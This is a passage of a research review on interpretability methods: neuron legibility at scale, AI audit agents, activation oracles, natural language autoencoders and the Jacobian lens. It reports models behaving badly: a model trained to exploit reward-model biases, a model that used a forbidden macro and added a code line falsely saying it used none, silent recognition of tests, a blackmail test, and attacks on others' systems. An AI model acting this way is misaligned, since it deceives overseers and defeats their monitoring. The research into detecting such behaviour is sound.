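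Interventions also become harder to interpret. Activation patching works best when two prompts are identical except in one place. If an early change leads an agent to run a different command, the text after that command also differs, so the two runs no longer have matching positions to compare. Researchers can instead run the model many times with and without the change and count how often a particular behavior occurs.

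Lindsey and colleagues did this on a small scale with a model that other researchers had trained to pursue a hidden goal of exploiting known biases in the systems that score models during training. Asked about top law schools, the model listed them and then abruptly changed the subject. In 50 continuations, it told the user to call 9-1-1 in 42% and to vote in 56%. The researchers had already identified latents related to the hidden goal, mainly from the texts on which the latents were active. A graph for just one word, the first after the list, showed that these latents contributed to the change of subject. Suppressing them reduced the 9-1-1 share to 6% and the voting share to 0%. A single-token explanation can therefore account for a longer behaviour if the behaviour depends on one identifiable moment. An agent that gradually drifts from its instructions over hundreds of steps may have no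 such moment.

### AI agents as analysts

If people can't read enough explanations, AI agents might read them instead. Sharkey and colleagues divide reverse engineering into three steps: splitting a network into parts, describing what the parts do, and testing the descriptions. Dictionaries already automate much of the first step, and language models routinely write short descriptions of latents. Agents could also choose experiments, run them and revise their explanations. In July 2025, Anthropic published a note on agents that use interpretability tools, among others, to audit models for unwanted behaviour.

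The clearest evidence from 2026 comes from AuditBench and Pando, because the researchers knew the right answer in both. AuditBench checked the agent's guesses against the planted behaviour, while Pando checked whether the agent's proposed rule predicted new answers. Pando's check is closer to ordinary scientific practice, and researchers could use it on models with nothing planted in them.

AuditBench's results look weaker if one considers using the agent on an unfamiliar model. Even with the best tool, the agent's ten guesses were all wrong in 42% of runs, and a successful run could include nine wrong guesses. A developer who didn't know the answer would have to test all ten, and would need a further test to find out whether the list included the true problem.

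An agent can also help develop methods. The agent that tried 78 variants of Pando's investigator could work so fast because the benchmark scored each variant automatically. Without such a score, faster analysis produces more explanations but doesn't make it easier to tell which are right. People could estimate how often an agent is wrong by checking a random sample of its explanations by hand, but at a few hours per explanation, checking just 100 would take several weeks.

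## Whether larger models are harder to interpret

A larger model takes longer to explain, but its individual parts may be no harder to understand. People who expect larger models to be harder to interpret usually give three reasons: these models have more parts, store more features in overlapping directions, and learn concepts that people don't share.

### More parts

GPT-2 small has 36,864 neurons, while Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba with 32 billion parameters, has about 1.6 million. The extra work is manageable because doubling both the depth and the width of a model multiplies its parameters by about eight but its neurons by only four, and because AI agents can describe many neurons in parallel.

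The neurons without a good description are a bigger problem. If 3% of neurons lack one, that is about 1,100 neurons in GPT-2 small and 49,000 in Qwen3-32B, which is more than GPT-2 small has in total. The number of connections also grows faster than the number of neurons, so describing every neuron could still leave most of the computation unexplained.

### More overlap

Under the superposition hypothesis, features would overlap more in larger models if the number of features grew faster than the space available to represent them. We can't check this directly because nobody knows how many features any language model has.

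The answer may also differ between parts of the model. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like superposition in the residual stream but not among the MLP neurons. She argues that overlap everywhere would cause too much interference, and that the residual stream has much more need for compression. That need seems to grow with size. GPT-2 small's MLP neurons all write to the same 768 residual stream dimensions, which is 48 neurons per dimension, while Qwen3-32B has 320 per dimension. But a wider residual stream has room for many more nearly perpendicular directions, so the higher ratio doesn't prove that features interfere more.

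Much of the early evidence for superposition came from InceptionV1, an image classifier from 2014. One of its neurons responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Nick Cammarata, who helped make such neurons famous, argues against his earlier view in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay Goodfire published in October 2026. He now thinks this neuron detects a V shape that cat faces and car fronts share.

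Cammarata also trained versions of an improved InceptionV1 across a 300-fold range of sizes and found all of them broadly legible. Neurons in the larger versions covered narrower concepts, such as particular kinds of car rather than cars in general. Leiphone's *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*, a Chinese account of the essay, describes a harsher test, in which Cammarata cut one layer from 480 neurons to 10 and retrained the network from scratch. All ten neurons were interpretable, although they should have mixed unrelated features if networks combine such features when they have too few neurons. One of the ten had merged ten detectors for curves at different angles.

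This is good evidence against arbitrary packing in that layer. However, the layer detects simple shapes, which are easy to merge into broader ones, whereas a language model must store many unrelated facts. There is also evidence of overlap in InceptionV1 itself. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) reports that sparse autoencoders split some of its polysemantic neurons into cleaner features and revealed curve detectors that nobody had seen among the neurons. Cammarata found that autoencoder features responded more broadly than the original neurons, so the two accounts disagree about whether the features or the neurons are cleaner.

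In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) usually had to change many neurons before a language model got a fact wrong, but those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact. This partly answers the problem of storing facts, since a model can spread a fact across many neurons without making each of them uninterpretable.

### Stranger concepts

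Mario Krenn, who researches AI for physics at the University of Tübingen, expects computers to find solutions that physicists can't understand, according to Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Explores Whether Humans Can Understand What AI Learns* (2026). He thinks tools, possibly AI-based ones, could break such solutions into manageable pieces.

Been Kim of Google DeepMind tested whether people can learn a network's concepts. She had chess grandmasters solve puzzles that illustrated ideas from AlphaZero, DeepMind's chess-playing system. The grandmasters got better at the puzzles, and their comments suggested that they partly understood the ideas, though it was hard to tell how completely. The best human experts can therefore learn concepts from a network that are new to them. But Kim taught with puzzles instead of verbal explanations, so a method that requires a short written description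 of every concept might class some learnable concepts as unreadable.

Models also don't necessarily become steadily stranger as they become more capable. Around 2017, Chris Olah, an interpretability researcher now at Anthropic, drew a curve in which models become harder to understand as they move beyond simple rules, easier as they learn the crisp concepts people use, and harder again as they move beyond those concepts. When *Is the "Valley of Confused Abstractions" real?* asked whether language models follow this curve, Olah replied that people shouldn't take it too seriously.

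### Scoring a description of a neuron

To find out whether neurons in large models are less legible, researchers need a score that they can calculate for thousands of neurons. OpenAI's *Language Models Can Explain Neurons in Language Models* (2023) popularized an automated procedure:

1. Show a language model some texts along with the neuron's activation on each token, and ask it for a short description of what the neuron responds to.
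2. Give a language model that description and other texts without the activations, and have it predict the activation on each token.
3. Calculate the correlation between the predicted and the real activations.

A score of 1 means the predictions rise and fall exactly with the real activations, and 0 means the description is useless for predicting them.

The score depends heavily on which texts researchers use in the second step. One of Cammarata's examples is a neuron that responds strongly to the Titanic and weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that its activations on five words are 10 for "Titanic", 2 for "voyage", 2 for "steam" and 0 for two others. A model given the description "the Titanic" predicts 10, 0, 0, 0 and 0, which has a correlation of 0.97 with the real activations. If the text doesn't mention the Titanic, the real activations might be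 2, 2, 0, 0 and 0. The model then predicts 0 for every word, so the description has no predictive value.

### From 1.7% to about 90%

OpenAI used GPT-4 to describe the neurons of GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters. Cammarata, who started this work, says about 1.7% of neurons counted as interpretable by the project's most generous measure. OpenAI reported that its technique worked worse on larger models, possibly because later layers were harder to explain.

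Very small models also looked hard to interpret. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) studied a single-layer transformer. According to Cammarata, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14 on the paper's rubric, meaning the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it. The team instead trained a sparse autoencoder and extracted many interpretable features.

Descriptions then improved. In 2024 Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, trained an 8-billion-parameter model to write them and released a description of every neuron in Llama 3.1 8B. These descriptions scored about as well as human experts' descriptions in automated tests.

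Cammarata's essay gives much higher figures for legibility. In many current models, a neuron's activation can be strongly positive or strongly negative, and he counts each side, or pole, separately. From preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, he estimates that roughly 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots, about 7% have two related jobs, and about 2–4% are not yet understood. He calls the essay a working hypothesis. He reports similar results for models with up to trillions of parameters, such as Kimi K3, but leaves the details to a companion paper.

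*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, November 2026) gave firmer evidence for a smaller model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model that has 35 billion parameters and uses about 3 billion of them for each token. Tigges and colleagues first tested how many neuron activations the model needs. When they ablated the weakest 92.2% of the activations in the experts on each forward pass, the model's prediction loss rose by only 2.9%.

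This means someone explaining a single output can ignore most of the neurons. Different neurons are active on different texts, so it doesn't mean that 92% of them are unnecessary. A small rise in loss can also correspond to much less training, as it did for OpenAI's GPT-4 dictionary.

They then had AI agents experiment on neurons and write descriptions, which they tested in three ways:

- A judge model used the description to predict whether the neuron would fire in a passage, and was right 95% of the time when the alternatives were random texts.
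- A model used the description to simulate the neuron's strong activations token by token. Substituting these for the real ones repaired 73% of the repairable damage from ablating the neuron.
- A model used the description to write texts that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

The simulation is the most demanding of these tests because it checks whether a description captures enough of the neuron's activity to be useful to the rest of the model. The 95% figure is easier to achieve, since a description only has to separate relevant passages from random ones. A description that didn't distinguish the Titanic from other ships could still do well on that test.

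### How the criteria changed

The figures since 2023 can't show how much more legible neurons have become, because the researchers measured different things:

| Work | Model | What the researchers measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2023 | GPT-2 XL | Neurons that count as interpretable by the most generous measure | 1.7% |
| Bricken and colleagues | One-layer transformer | Median rating of a neuron by a person | 0 out of 14 |
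| Cammarata | Qwen3-32B | Poles with one main job, allowing related offshoots | About 90% |
| Tigges and colleagues | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Accuracy at predicting whether a neuron fires, against random text | 95% |

Cammarata acknowledges that the share of neurons with one job depends on how weak an activation must be for him to ignore it, and on what he counts as "one thing", such as whether closely related idioms in two languages count as one job or two. When he examined small samples more closely and considered only strong activations, about 97% of neurons were not arbitrary mixtures. He included an overall number because early reviewers wanted one, and advises readers to treat it as a rough guide.

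The allowance for related offshoots also matters. Cammarata describes one neuron that first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". He calls this growth recursive generalization and believes it accounts for most of the remaining apparent polysemanticity. The explanation is plausible for this neuron, but a clever observer can connect almost any two concepts in a few steps. Such explanations are more convincing when researchers watch a neuron acquire its offshoots during training, as Cammarata says he has done, than when they work out the connection afterwards.

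The count changes again if researchers look at what a neuron adds to the model's output instead of what activates it. Shone and Dunlap found a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that promotes the word "John" both in prompts about John the Ripper, a program that cracks passwords, and in prompts about who wrote the fourth Gospel. The texts that activate the neuron are about unrelated topics, but its effect on the output is the same. The automated description of when it activates, produced with Transluce's published method, doesn't mention John. In about 1% or fewer of the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at the same time. This doesn't show that 99% of neurons have one meaning, since a neuron could add different concepts on different occasions.

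Better tools, looser criteria and more legible models could all have contributed to the rise from 1.7% to 90%. To separate these causes, researchers would have to apply the same tools and criteria to old and new models. Cammarata came closest to doing this, with InceptionV1. When he retrained the original design and examined it with current tools, its deep layers were still messy. When he improved the architecture without changing the model's size or training data, 99–100% of the neurons in the last layer became easy to interpret. At least part of the improvement in this case therefore seems to be in the model itself, and it came from the architecture rather than size.

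It is less clear whether the same holds for image models in general. According to Leiphone, Cammarata believes better-performing models are easier to interpret. But in a 2023 experiment on nine image classifiers, people tried to tell which pictures would strongly activate a given unit, and none of the newer classifiers was easier for them than InceptionV1. The tools of the time, which Cammarata blames for many earlier failures, may have limited that experiment.

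Automated scores also need a baseline before anyone can compare them across model sizes. Heap and colleagues found that descriptions of autoencoder latents scored well even on randomly initialized transformers, and descriptions of neurons might too. A score of 95% would therefore be more informative alongside the score for an untrained copy of the same model.

### What readable neurons leave unexplained

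Several researchers think readers have concluded too much from the essay. According to Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Reports Researcher's Claim That AI Models May Be Easier* (2026), Chris Potts called it little more than a hunch and said it doesn't make the underlying problems easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's workings. Neel Nanda found the work interesting but didn't think it significantly changed the overall picture, and IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* (2026) reports that he thinks it stretches the word "readable" too far.

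Hilton's 0.01% and Cammarata's 90% can both be roughly right. Someone could know what every transistor in a processor does and still not know how the processor runs a program. Similarly, a description such as "promotes the word John" doesn't explain how the model arrived at John as the answer. Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) are more critical in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, and blame the field's lack of insight into AI behaviour on a flawed basic assumption. Cammarata accepts that it is an open question how much combinations of neurons matter, and says that his results are not a full solution.

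*Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) argues that a description that works on ordinary text may not help, because people want interpretability mainly to predict what a model will do in unfamiliar situations. The post suggests testing descriptions on random sequences whose pattern the model has to learn from the prompt, on gibberish, on strange tokens that make models misbehave, on system prompts and on jailbreaks. It also proposes a simple baseline, that an explanation should be more informative about the model's behaviour than the prompt alone.

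This objection seems right, and the Titanic example shows how much the choice of text can matter even when the text is ordinary. If descriptions fail mainly on unusual inputs, a model could have a very high average score and still be unreadable in the cases that matter most for safety. The objection doesn't show that descriptions do fail on those inputs, but the tests that testingthewaters proposes would be fairly easy to run.

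Neurons have done fairly well in practical tests. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) chose neurons by what activates them and what they add to the output, without training anything. The neurons generally detected harmful text better than a search for keywords or similar passages, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labeled examples. They steered models about as well as trained methods, and helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in models that had been given additional training.

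### From small models to large ones

Researchers hope that what they learn from small models will apply to large ones. There is better evidence that methods keep working than that particular explanations stay true. Sparse autoencoders found meaningful features in Bricken's one-layer transformer and, less than a year later, in Claude 3 Sonnet. Lieberum and colleagues used tools developed on much smaller models to locate the components behind Chinchilla's multiple-choice answers. Attribution patching had about the same error on indirect object identification in Llama 3.1 8B as in GPT-2 small.

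A method can keep working in this sense while the evidence for it gets weaker, as happened with the description scores that Heap and colleagues tested on increasingly large models. The ranking of methods can also change. EAP-IG clearly outperformed plain attribution patching in Qwen 2.5 0.5B but had no lead in Llama 3.1 8B.

Cammarata's image models suggest that particular explanations of a small model can remain correct for a larger one. If one neuron for cars becomes several neurons for kinds of car as a model grows, a description of the small model is a correct but less detailed description of the large one. Nobody has shown that circuits in language models grow in the same way. Larger models also have abilities that smaller ones lack. The small version of Chinchilla could barely do the multiple-choice test, so it probably contained no working version of the mechanism that Lieberum and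 colleagues found in the large one.

The models that companies sell also differ from the ones researchers study in more than size. testingthewaters expects at least some of Goodfire's results to transfer directly, but points out that nobody outside the leading labs can check whether they hold for models with unpublished architectures. This is a serious concern because Cammarata found that changing InceptionV1's architecture while keeping its size constant made a messy last layer readable. A different change might make a readable layer messy.

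## Translating a model's activations into text, and checking the translation

Even with a good description of every neuron, someone still has to work out what thousands of active neurons mean together. Activation verbalizers are meant to skip that step by describing a whole activation in words.

The verbalizer, the model that translates activations into text, is usually a copy of the target model, so its size grows with the target's. A copy also starts with the same concepts, stored in nearly the same format. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, tested how much this similarity matters. A verbalizer made from Llama 3.1 8B correctly named a country's currency from Llama's activations 79% of the time. A verbalizer made from Ministral 8B, a model of the same size from another company, almost never did, even after training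 on Llama's activations.

But a copy also has the target's knowledge and fluency, so it can write a convincing description without getting much information from the activation.

### Activation oracles

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained verbalizers to answer questions about activations. An oracle's prompt contains some placeholder tokens followed by a question, such as "Is this a positive sentiment?" After the oracle's second layer, the researchers add one of the target's activations at each placeholder:

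*h*(new) = *h* + ‖*h*‖ · *v* / ‖*v*‖

Here *h* is the oracle's own activation and *v* is the target's. The scaling gives *v* the same length as *h*, whichever layer *v* came from.

The group trained the oracles on about a million examples of three kinds: questions about the instructions a model had received before a conversation, yes-or-no questions about texts, and predictions of up to 20 tokens before or after the tokens whose activations the oracles were given. The prediction task needs no labels, so researchers can generate as many examples as they like. Training took 10 GPU-hours for Qwen3 8B and 90, on somewhat newer chips, for Llama 3.3 70B, so training time grew roughly in proportion to model size. The group also trained oracles for Gemma 2 9B and Claude 3.5 Haiku.

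They then tested the oracles on models that hide information. Twenty versions of Gemma had learned to give hints about a secret word without saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier white-box method. On a version of Llama that followed coded instructions without revealing them, the oracle scored 59% against 52%. When black-box methods are included, the oracles matched or beat the best earlier method on three of four tasks.

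These are clear improvements, but an investigator looking for the secret word would still get a wrong answer about four times out of five. Nothing in the answer would show that it was wrong, because the training didn't teach the oracles to express doubt. Karvonen and colleagues also found that simple prompting did well at a more everyday task, detecting when a model is making things up.

### Natural language autoencoders

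An oracle is only useful if someone thinks of the right question. The natural language autoencoder, which Anthropic published in May 2026, doesn't need one. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two models together:

1. Run the target model on a text and record its activation *h* at one token, in one middle or late layer.
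2. Put *h* into the prompt of the verbalizer, a copy of the target, in place of a token. The verbalizer writes a description of up to about 500 tokens.
3. Give the description, and nothing else, to the reconstructor, a copy of the target that ends at the layer *h* came from. It produces a rebuilt activation *ĥ*.
4. Calculate the error, ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖².
5. Adjust the reconstructor by gradient descent to reduce the error. Adjust the verbalizer by reinforcement learning, which makes it more likely to write descriptions that lead to small errors.

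The verbalizer needs reinforcement learning because a gradient can't pass through a choice of words. The researchers report the quality of the reconstruction as

score = 1 − average error / variance of the activations

which is 0 if the reconstructor always returns the average activation and 1 if it is perfect. Their autoencoders reached 0.6 to 0.8.

The reconstruction error can fall even as the descriptions become garbled, which happened in some early experiments. The researchers therefore trained both models on written summaries before the main training, and added a penalty that keeps the verbalizer's writing from drifting too far.

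Those summaries were educated guesses by Claude Opus 4.5, which read a piece of text, without any activations, and listed what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of it. This preparation alone gave a reconstruction score of 0.3 to 0.4, about half the final score. Fraser-Taliente's group acknowledges that the preparation builds unknown biases into the descriptions.

The main training for Gemma 3 27B took a day and a half on 16 GPUs, or 576 GPU-hours. Generating the descriptions also takes a lot of compute. At 500 tokens per description, describing every token of a 10,000-token transcript at a single layer would produce five million tokens of text. The researchers consider it impractical to do this for much longer transcripts, so they describe only selected parts of those.

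Of the autoencoders trained for Claude 3.5 Haiku, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, the one for Opus had the lowest reconstruction score, but its descriptions did best on four of five tests of whether they contained information that should be in the activation, such as a user's occupation. A lower reconstruction score can therefore go with more informative text. The comparison can't show that descriptions get better as models grow, because the training budgets differed.

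### What the descriptions found in audits

Anthropic used the method while auditing Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview before their release. An early version of Opus sometimes answered English messages in Russian or another language. In one case, the descriptions mentioned Russian long before the answer began, and even before the word "vodka" appeared in the user's message. This led the researchers to suspect that some training examples were faulty because someone had translated the prompt into English but left the reply in the original language. They then found such examples in the training data, and this independent confirmation makes the case one of the most convincing.

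In another case, Mythos Preview used a macro in a task that prohibited macros and added a line to its code saying it had used none. The descriptions referred to misleading a grader, although the model had not written anything about doing so.

The researchers also looked for signs that Opus recognized tests without saying so. For each transcript, they described the activations at 50 random tokens of the model's response and flagged the transcript if any description referred to an evaluation. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that this method flagged 16% of transcripts from a test of destructive actions while coding, although the model never voiced suspicion in them. The method flagged 26% of problems from SWE-bench Verified, a standard programming benchmark, and less than 1% of ordinary conversations.

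These percentages don't measure how strongly the model suspected a test. A transcript is flagged if even one of its 50 descriptions is, so flagging 0.6% of descriptions at random would flag 26% of transcripts. The contrast with ordinary conversations is more informative because the procedure was the same, but it could partly reflect differences in the text. For example, "Consistent with swebench task format" counted as a sign of awareness, but a model could represent a problem's format without representing any suspicion about why it was being asked.

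Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore rewrote the prompts of eleven tests to be more realistic, and the share of flagged transcripts stayed the same or fell each time. The descriptions could still have come from the text, since the rewriting changed it. In a better check, they added or subtracted a direction in the activations associated with being tested. On all six tests, the share rose when they added it and fell when they subtracted it. The descriptions therefore depend on something in the activations, though the steered model may also have written different responses. The method also missed cases on a test of whether the model would resort to blackmail, where it flagged fewer transcripts than the researchers found by reading what the model wrote.

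A test with a known answer again used the version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that other researchers had trained to exploit biases in scoring models. An AI agent found this hidden goal in 12–15% of its investigations when it had a natural language autoencoder but no access to the training data. With other tools, including sparse autoencoders, it succeeded less than 3% of the time.

The researchers had advantages that an auditor of an unfamiliar model would lack. They trained the autoencoder at a layer where earlier work had already found a relevant feature, and text from autoencoders trained at a later layer never mentioned scoring models. They had also changed the grading rules to give credit for evidence from the model's internals, because the old rules undervalued it. How much the autoencoder helped also depended on what else the agent could search. When the agent had only the pretraining data,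 which included the documents about the biases, searching worked well and the autoencoder added nothing. When it had all the training data, it seemed to search mainly the data from later training stages, which didn't include those documents, and the autoencoder raised its success rate. Without training data, the agent still failed in at least 85% of its investigations, even with the autoencoder.

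### The Jacobian lens

A cheaper method gives a list of words instead of a paragraph. In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced the Jacobian lens, which estimates which words an activation makes a model more likely to produce, either immediately or later in the text. For each layer, they calculate

*J* = average of ∂*h*(final) / ∂*h*

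This matrix gives the average effect of a small change in the layer's activation *h* on the final layer's activations, at the same position and all later ones, over 1,000 prompts. Averaging removes effects that are specific to one prompt. Apart from a rescaling step, the readout is then

scores = *W J h*

where *W* is the matrix that the model itself uses to turn final activations into logits. The words with the highest scores form the list.

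Once the matrices exist, a readout takes a few matrix multiplications. For a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B, these require about 5 billion arithmetic operations, compared with about 400 trillion for a full copy of the model to write a 500-token description.

When Claude Sonnet 4.5 counted to five, the word lists included "halfway" and "done", which appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. For the model trained to exploit scoring biases, the lists included "reward" and "bias". In some safety tests they included "fake" and "fictional", and ablating the corresponding directions could cause harmful behaviour that the model had not otherwise shown. This is stronger evidence than the words alone because it links them to the model's behaviour. Outside commentaries by Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues include an independent replication of some of the findings on an open model.

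Translating activations with a fixed matrix leaves much less room for fabricated explanations than using a language model does. But the matrix covers only concepts that correspond to a single token, its output is mostly noise in the first third of the model, and the reader has to guess how the words fit together. For example, "reward" and "bias" could mean that the model is exploiting a biased reward or that it is reading an article about the subject.

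In October, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) presented the J++ lens, an improved version of the original lens, in *Circuits Updates*. Some positions in the text contribute very noisy gradients to the original lens's average. Ayonrinde and Lindsey therefore group similar activations, calculate a separate matrix for each group, and combine the matrices with learned weights, which mostly discard the groups that give poor readouts. The result is still one matrix per layer. They report that the J++ lens shows the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than the original, but they give no figures in the short update and describe their results as preliminary.

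### Descriptions that come from the prompt

If a verbalizer only recovers the prompt from the activation and comments on it, you could get the same result by giving the prompt to any language model. Li and colleagues tested two older kinds of verbalizer for this problem. One needs no training and copies an activation into another run of the model. The other is trained to answer questions about activations, using a dataset that later became part of the activation oracles' training data.

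They began with a common test, in which the verbalizer answers factual questions about something in the prompt, such as the currency of a country. As a baseline, they gave an ordinary copy of the model the prompt and the question but no activations. Averaged over six subjects, the baseline and the trained verbalizer both got 64% right for Llama. For Ministral, the baseline got 68% and the trained verbalizer got 61%. A good score on this test is therefore not evidence that a verbalizer reads anything beyond the prompt.

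They also showed that the prompt can be read from Llama's activations. They trained a model to reconstruct the prompt from the activations, then gave the reconstruction to a second model that never saw those activations. This second model named currencies correctly 82% of the time, compared with the verbalizer's 79%, and an athlete's sport 76% of the time, compared with the verbalizer's 84%.

To separate the target's knowledge from the verbalizer's, they taught the target facts about people who don't exist. In one version of the data, the facts fit what the person's name might suggest. In another, they shuffled the facts among the people, and in a third, they made up the answers too, including countries and foods. The verbalizer had learned none of this. These are the trained verbalizer's accuracies on Llama, in percent:

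| Question | Facts that fit the name | Shuffled facts | Invented answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 72 | 3 | 0 |
| Favorite board game | 42 | 1 | 0 |
| Favorite music | 33 | 6 | 0 |
| Favorite sport | 29 | 8 | 0 |
| Favorite food | 19 | 3 | 0 |

The verbalizer did well only when the answer could be guessed from the name. Li and colleagues then reversed the setup, training the verbalizer instead of the target on the invented facts. A faithful verbalizer should have scored zero, since the target had no information about these people, but this one gave the invented answers 12–45% of the time, depending on the question. It was apparently using the name to retrieve facts from its own training.

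These experiments used models with about 8 billion parameters and narrowly trained verbalizers, so newer ones might do better. Karvonen and colleagues repeated the test with shuffled facts. On open models, their oracles got about 14% right, compared with about 5% for untrained copies. On Claude 3.5 Haiku, the oracles got 35% right. The oracles had never learned these facts, so they must have read some of them from the activations. But the open models answered more than 80% of such questions correctly when asked directly, so the oracles missed most of the facts the models had learned. Some of the missed facts may not have been in the activations, because reading a name may not bring all the facts about a person into them.

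It is still hard to tell which ability an oracle is using. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) notes that an oracle could match an ideal one on many tests by reconstructing the surrounding text and answering from that. It also finds faults in the usual training data, and recommends using better conversations, along with activations from several layers and positions at once.

Fraser-Taliente's group acknowledges that a language model given the full prompt would probably score highly on most of the tests the group used to track progress. These tests can therefore be used to compare one natural language autoencoder with another, but they can't show that the method reveals anything hidden.

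The hidden-goal test is better because the goal appeared in none of the agent's prompts. However, the verbalizer began as a copy of the altered model, so it had been trained on the same documents about scoring biases. When it mentioned those biases, it could have been drawing on the activation or on its own training. This may not matter to an auditor who only wants to know what the model has learned, since both learned it from the same documents, but it matters to someone who wants to know why the model put chocolate in a particular recipe.

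### Descriptions that are partly invented

Natural language autoencoders also produce false statements about the prompt. For a rhyme about a hungry rabbit, the verbalizer's output included the quote "Wearing my white jacket", which wasn't in the prompt. Fraser-Taliente's group found such false claims at what they call a substantial rate, which stayed roughly flat during training even as the reconstructions kept improving.

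The researchers leave the cause open. Because the rate stayed flat, they think it less likely that the main training directly encourages false claims. But that training doesn't directly penalize them either, since it rewards a sentence for being useful to the reconstructor, which is not the same as being true. The contribution of a sentence is

error without the sentence − error with the sentence

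Given a text about Korean historical records, the verbalizer named a royal chronicle that the text didn't mention. That claim is false, but it may well reduce the reconstruction error because it points the reconstructor towards Korean history. A false sentence that the reconstructor ignores doesn't affect the error, so training doesn't discourage it.

When the researchers deleted claims one at a time, the error rose most for true claims, less for false claims related to the text, and least for unrelated ones. Training therefore favors true statements on average, but the pattern was too noisy to show which claims in a given description were false.

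The researchers also found that claims about the general theme of a text were true more often than names, quotations and other details, and that claims were more likely to be true if they recurred in the descriptions of neighboring tokens. To test whether the two models had developed a private code, the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, reordered their points and translated them into French. The reconstructions got only slightly worse, so the ordinary meaning of the words seems to carry most of the information.

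All these rules come from claims about the prompt, which anyone can check by reading it. Auditors care about claims such as "the model suspects a test", which can't be checked against anything comparable, and nobody knows whether the same rules apply to them. Repetition could be misleading for these claims, because the verbalizer may repeat the same wrong claim at every token if it has learned from its summaries that certain situations usually go with certain thoughts.

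Interventions can test such claims indirectly. In one experiment, researchers asked Opus for an odd number, but its instructions showed that even numbers would earn a reward, and it usually gave an even one. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description of one activation, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the two outputs to the model's activations. Opus then gave odd numbers more often, and the effect was larger than that of adding a random direction. In the rabbit rhyme, a similar edit from "rabbit" to "mouse" worked about half the time.

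This shows that the reconstructor can turn words into directions that affect the model in the expected way. It is weaker evidence that the original description was true, because a direction for "penalty" might steer the model away from even numbers whether or not the model had been representing the reward. The number experiment was also fragile, and the researchers couldn't reproduce the model's original behaviour through Anthropic's public service.

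Asking a direct question doesn't solve the problem. When the group turned its verbalizers into oracles, rewording a question changed the scores by around 10%, and the oracles confidently made up answers. The researchers found these harder to recognize than made-up details in free descriptions, because an oracle can use the question to make up a plausible answer.

### Anthropic's priorities in December 2026

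Anthropic's interpretability team nevertheless wants to put methods that read activations to practical use soon. According to Lindsey (2026), *Interpretability team priorities update*, the team used to work mainly towards a full account of the mechanisms inside neural networks, by splitting the networks into parts and describing how the parts interact. It now concentrates on work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind announced a similar change a year earlier. A full account has proved difficult, but translating activations into text is proving tractable.

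The change also reflects a growing need, because developers have relied on reading a model's written reasoning to catch problems, and newer models can do more without writing it down. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, and that OpenAI found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic also has to explain real incidents, including attacks by its models on other people's computer systems, and the explanation often depends on what a model was representing when it acted.

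Lindsey argues that if written reasoning becomes less informative, it becomes more urgent to improve, test and deploy monitors that inspect activations directly. In May, Anthropic considered natural language autoencoders too expensive for large-scale monitoring during training, and its researchers try to confirm the descriptions' findings by independent methods before fully trusting them. The evidence supports this caution. An investigator can check a false alarm by comparing the description with the transcript, trying an intervention or searching the training data, as the researchers did when Opus answered in Russian. An important omission is harder to catch because nothing in the description shows that there is anything to investigate.
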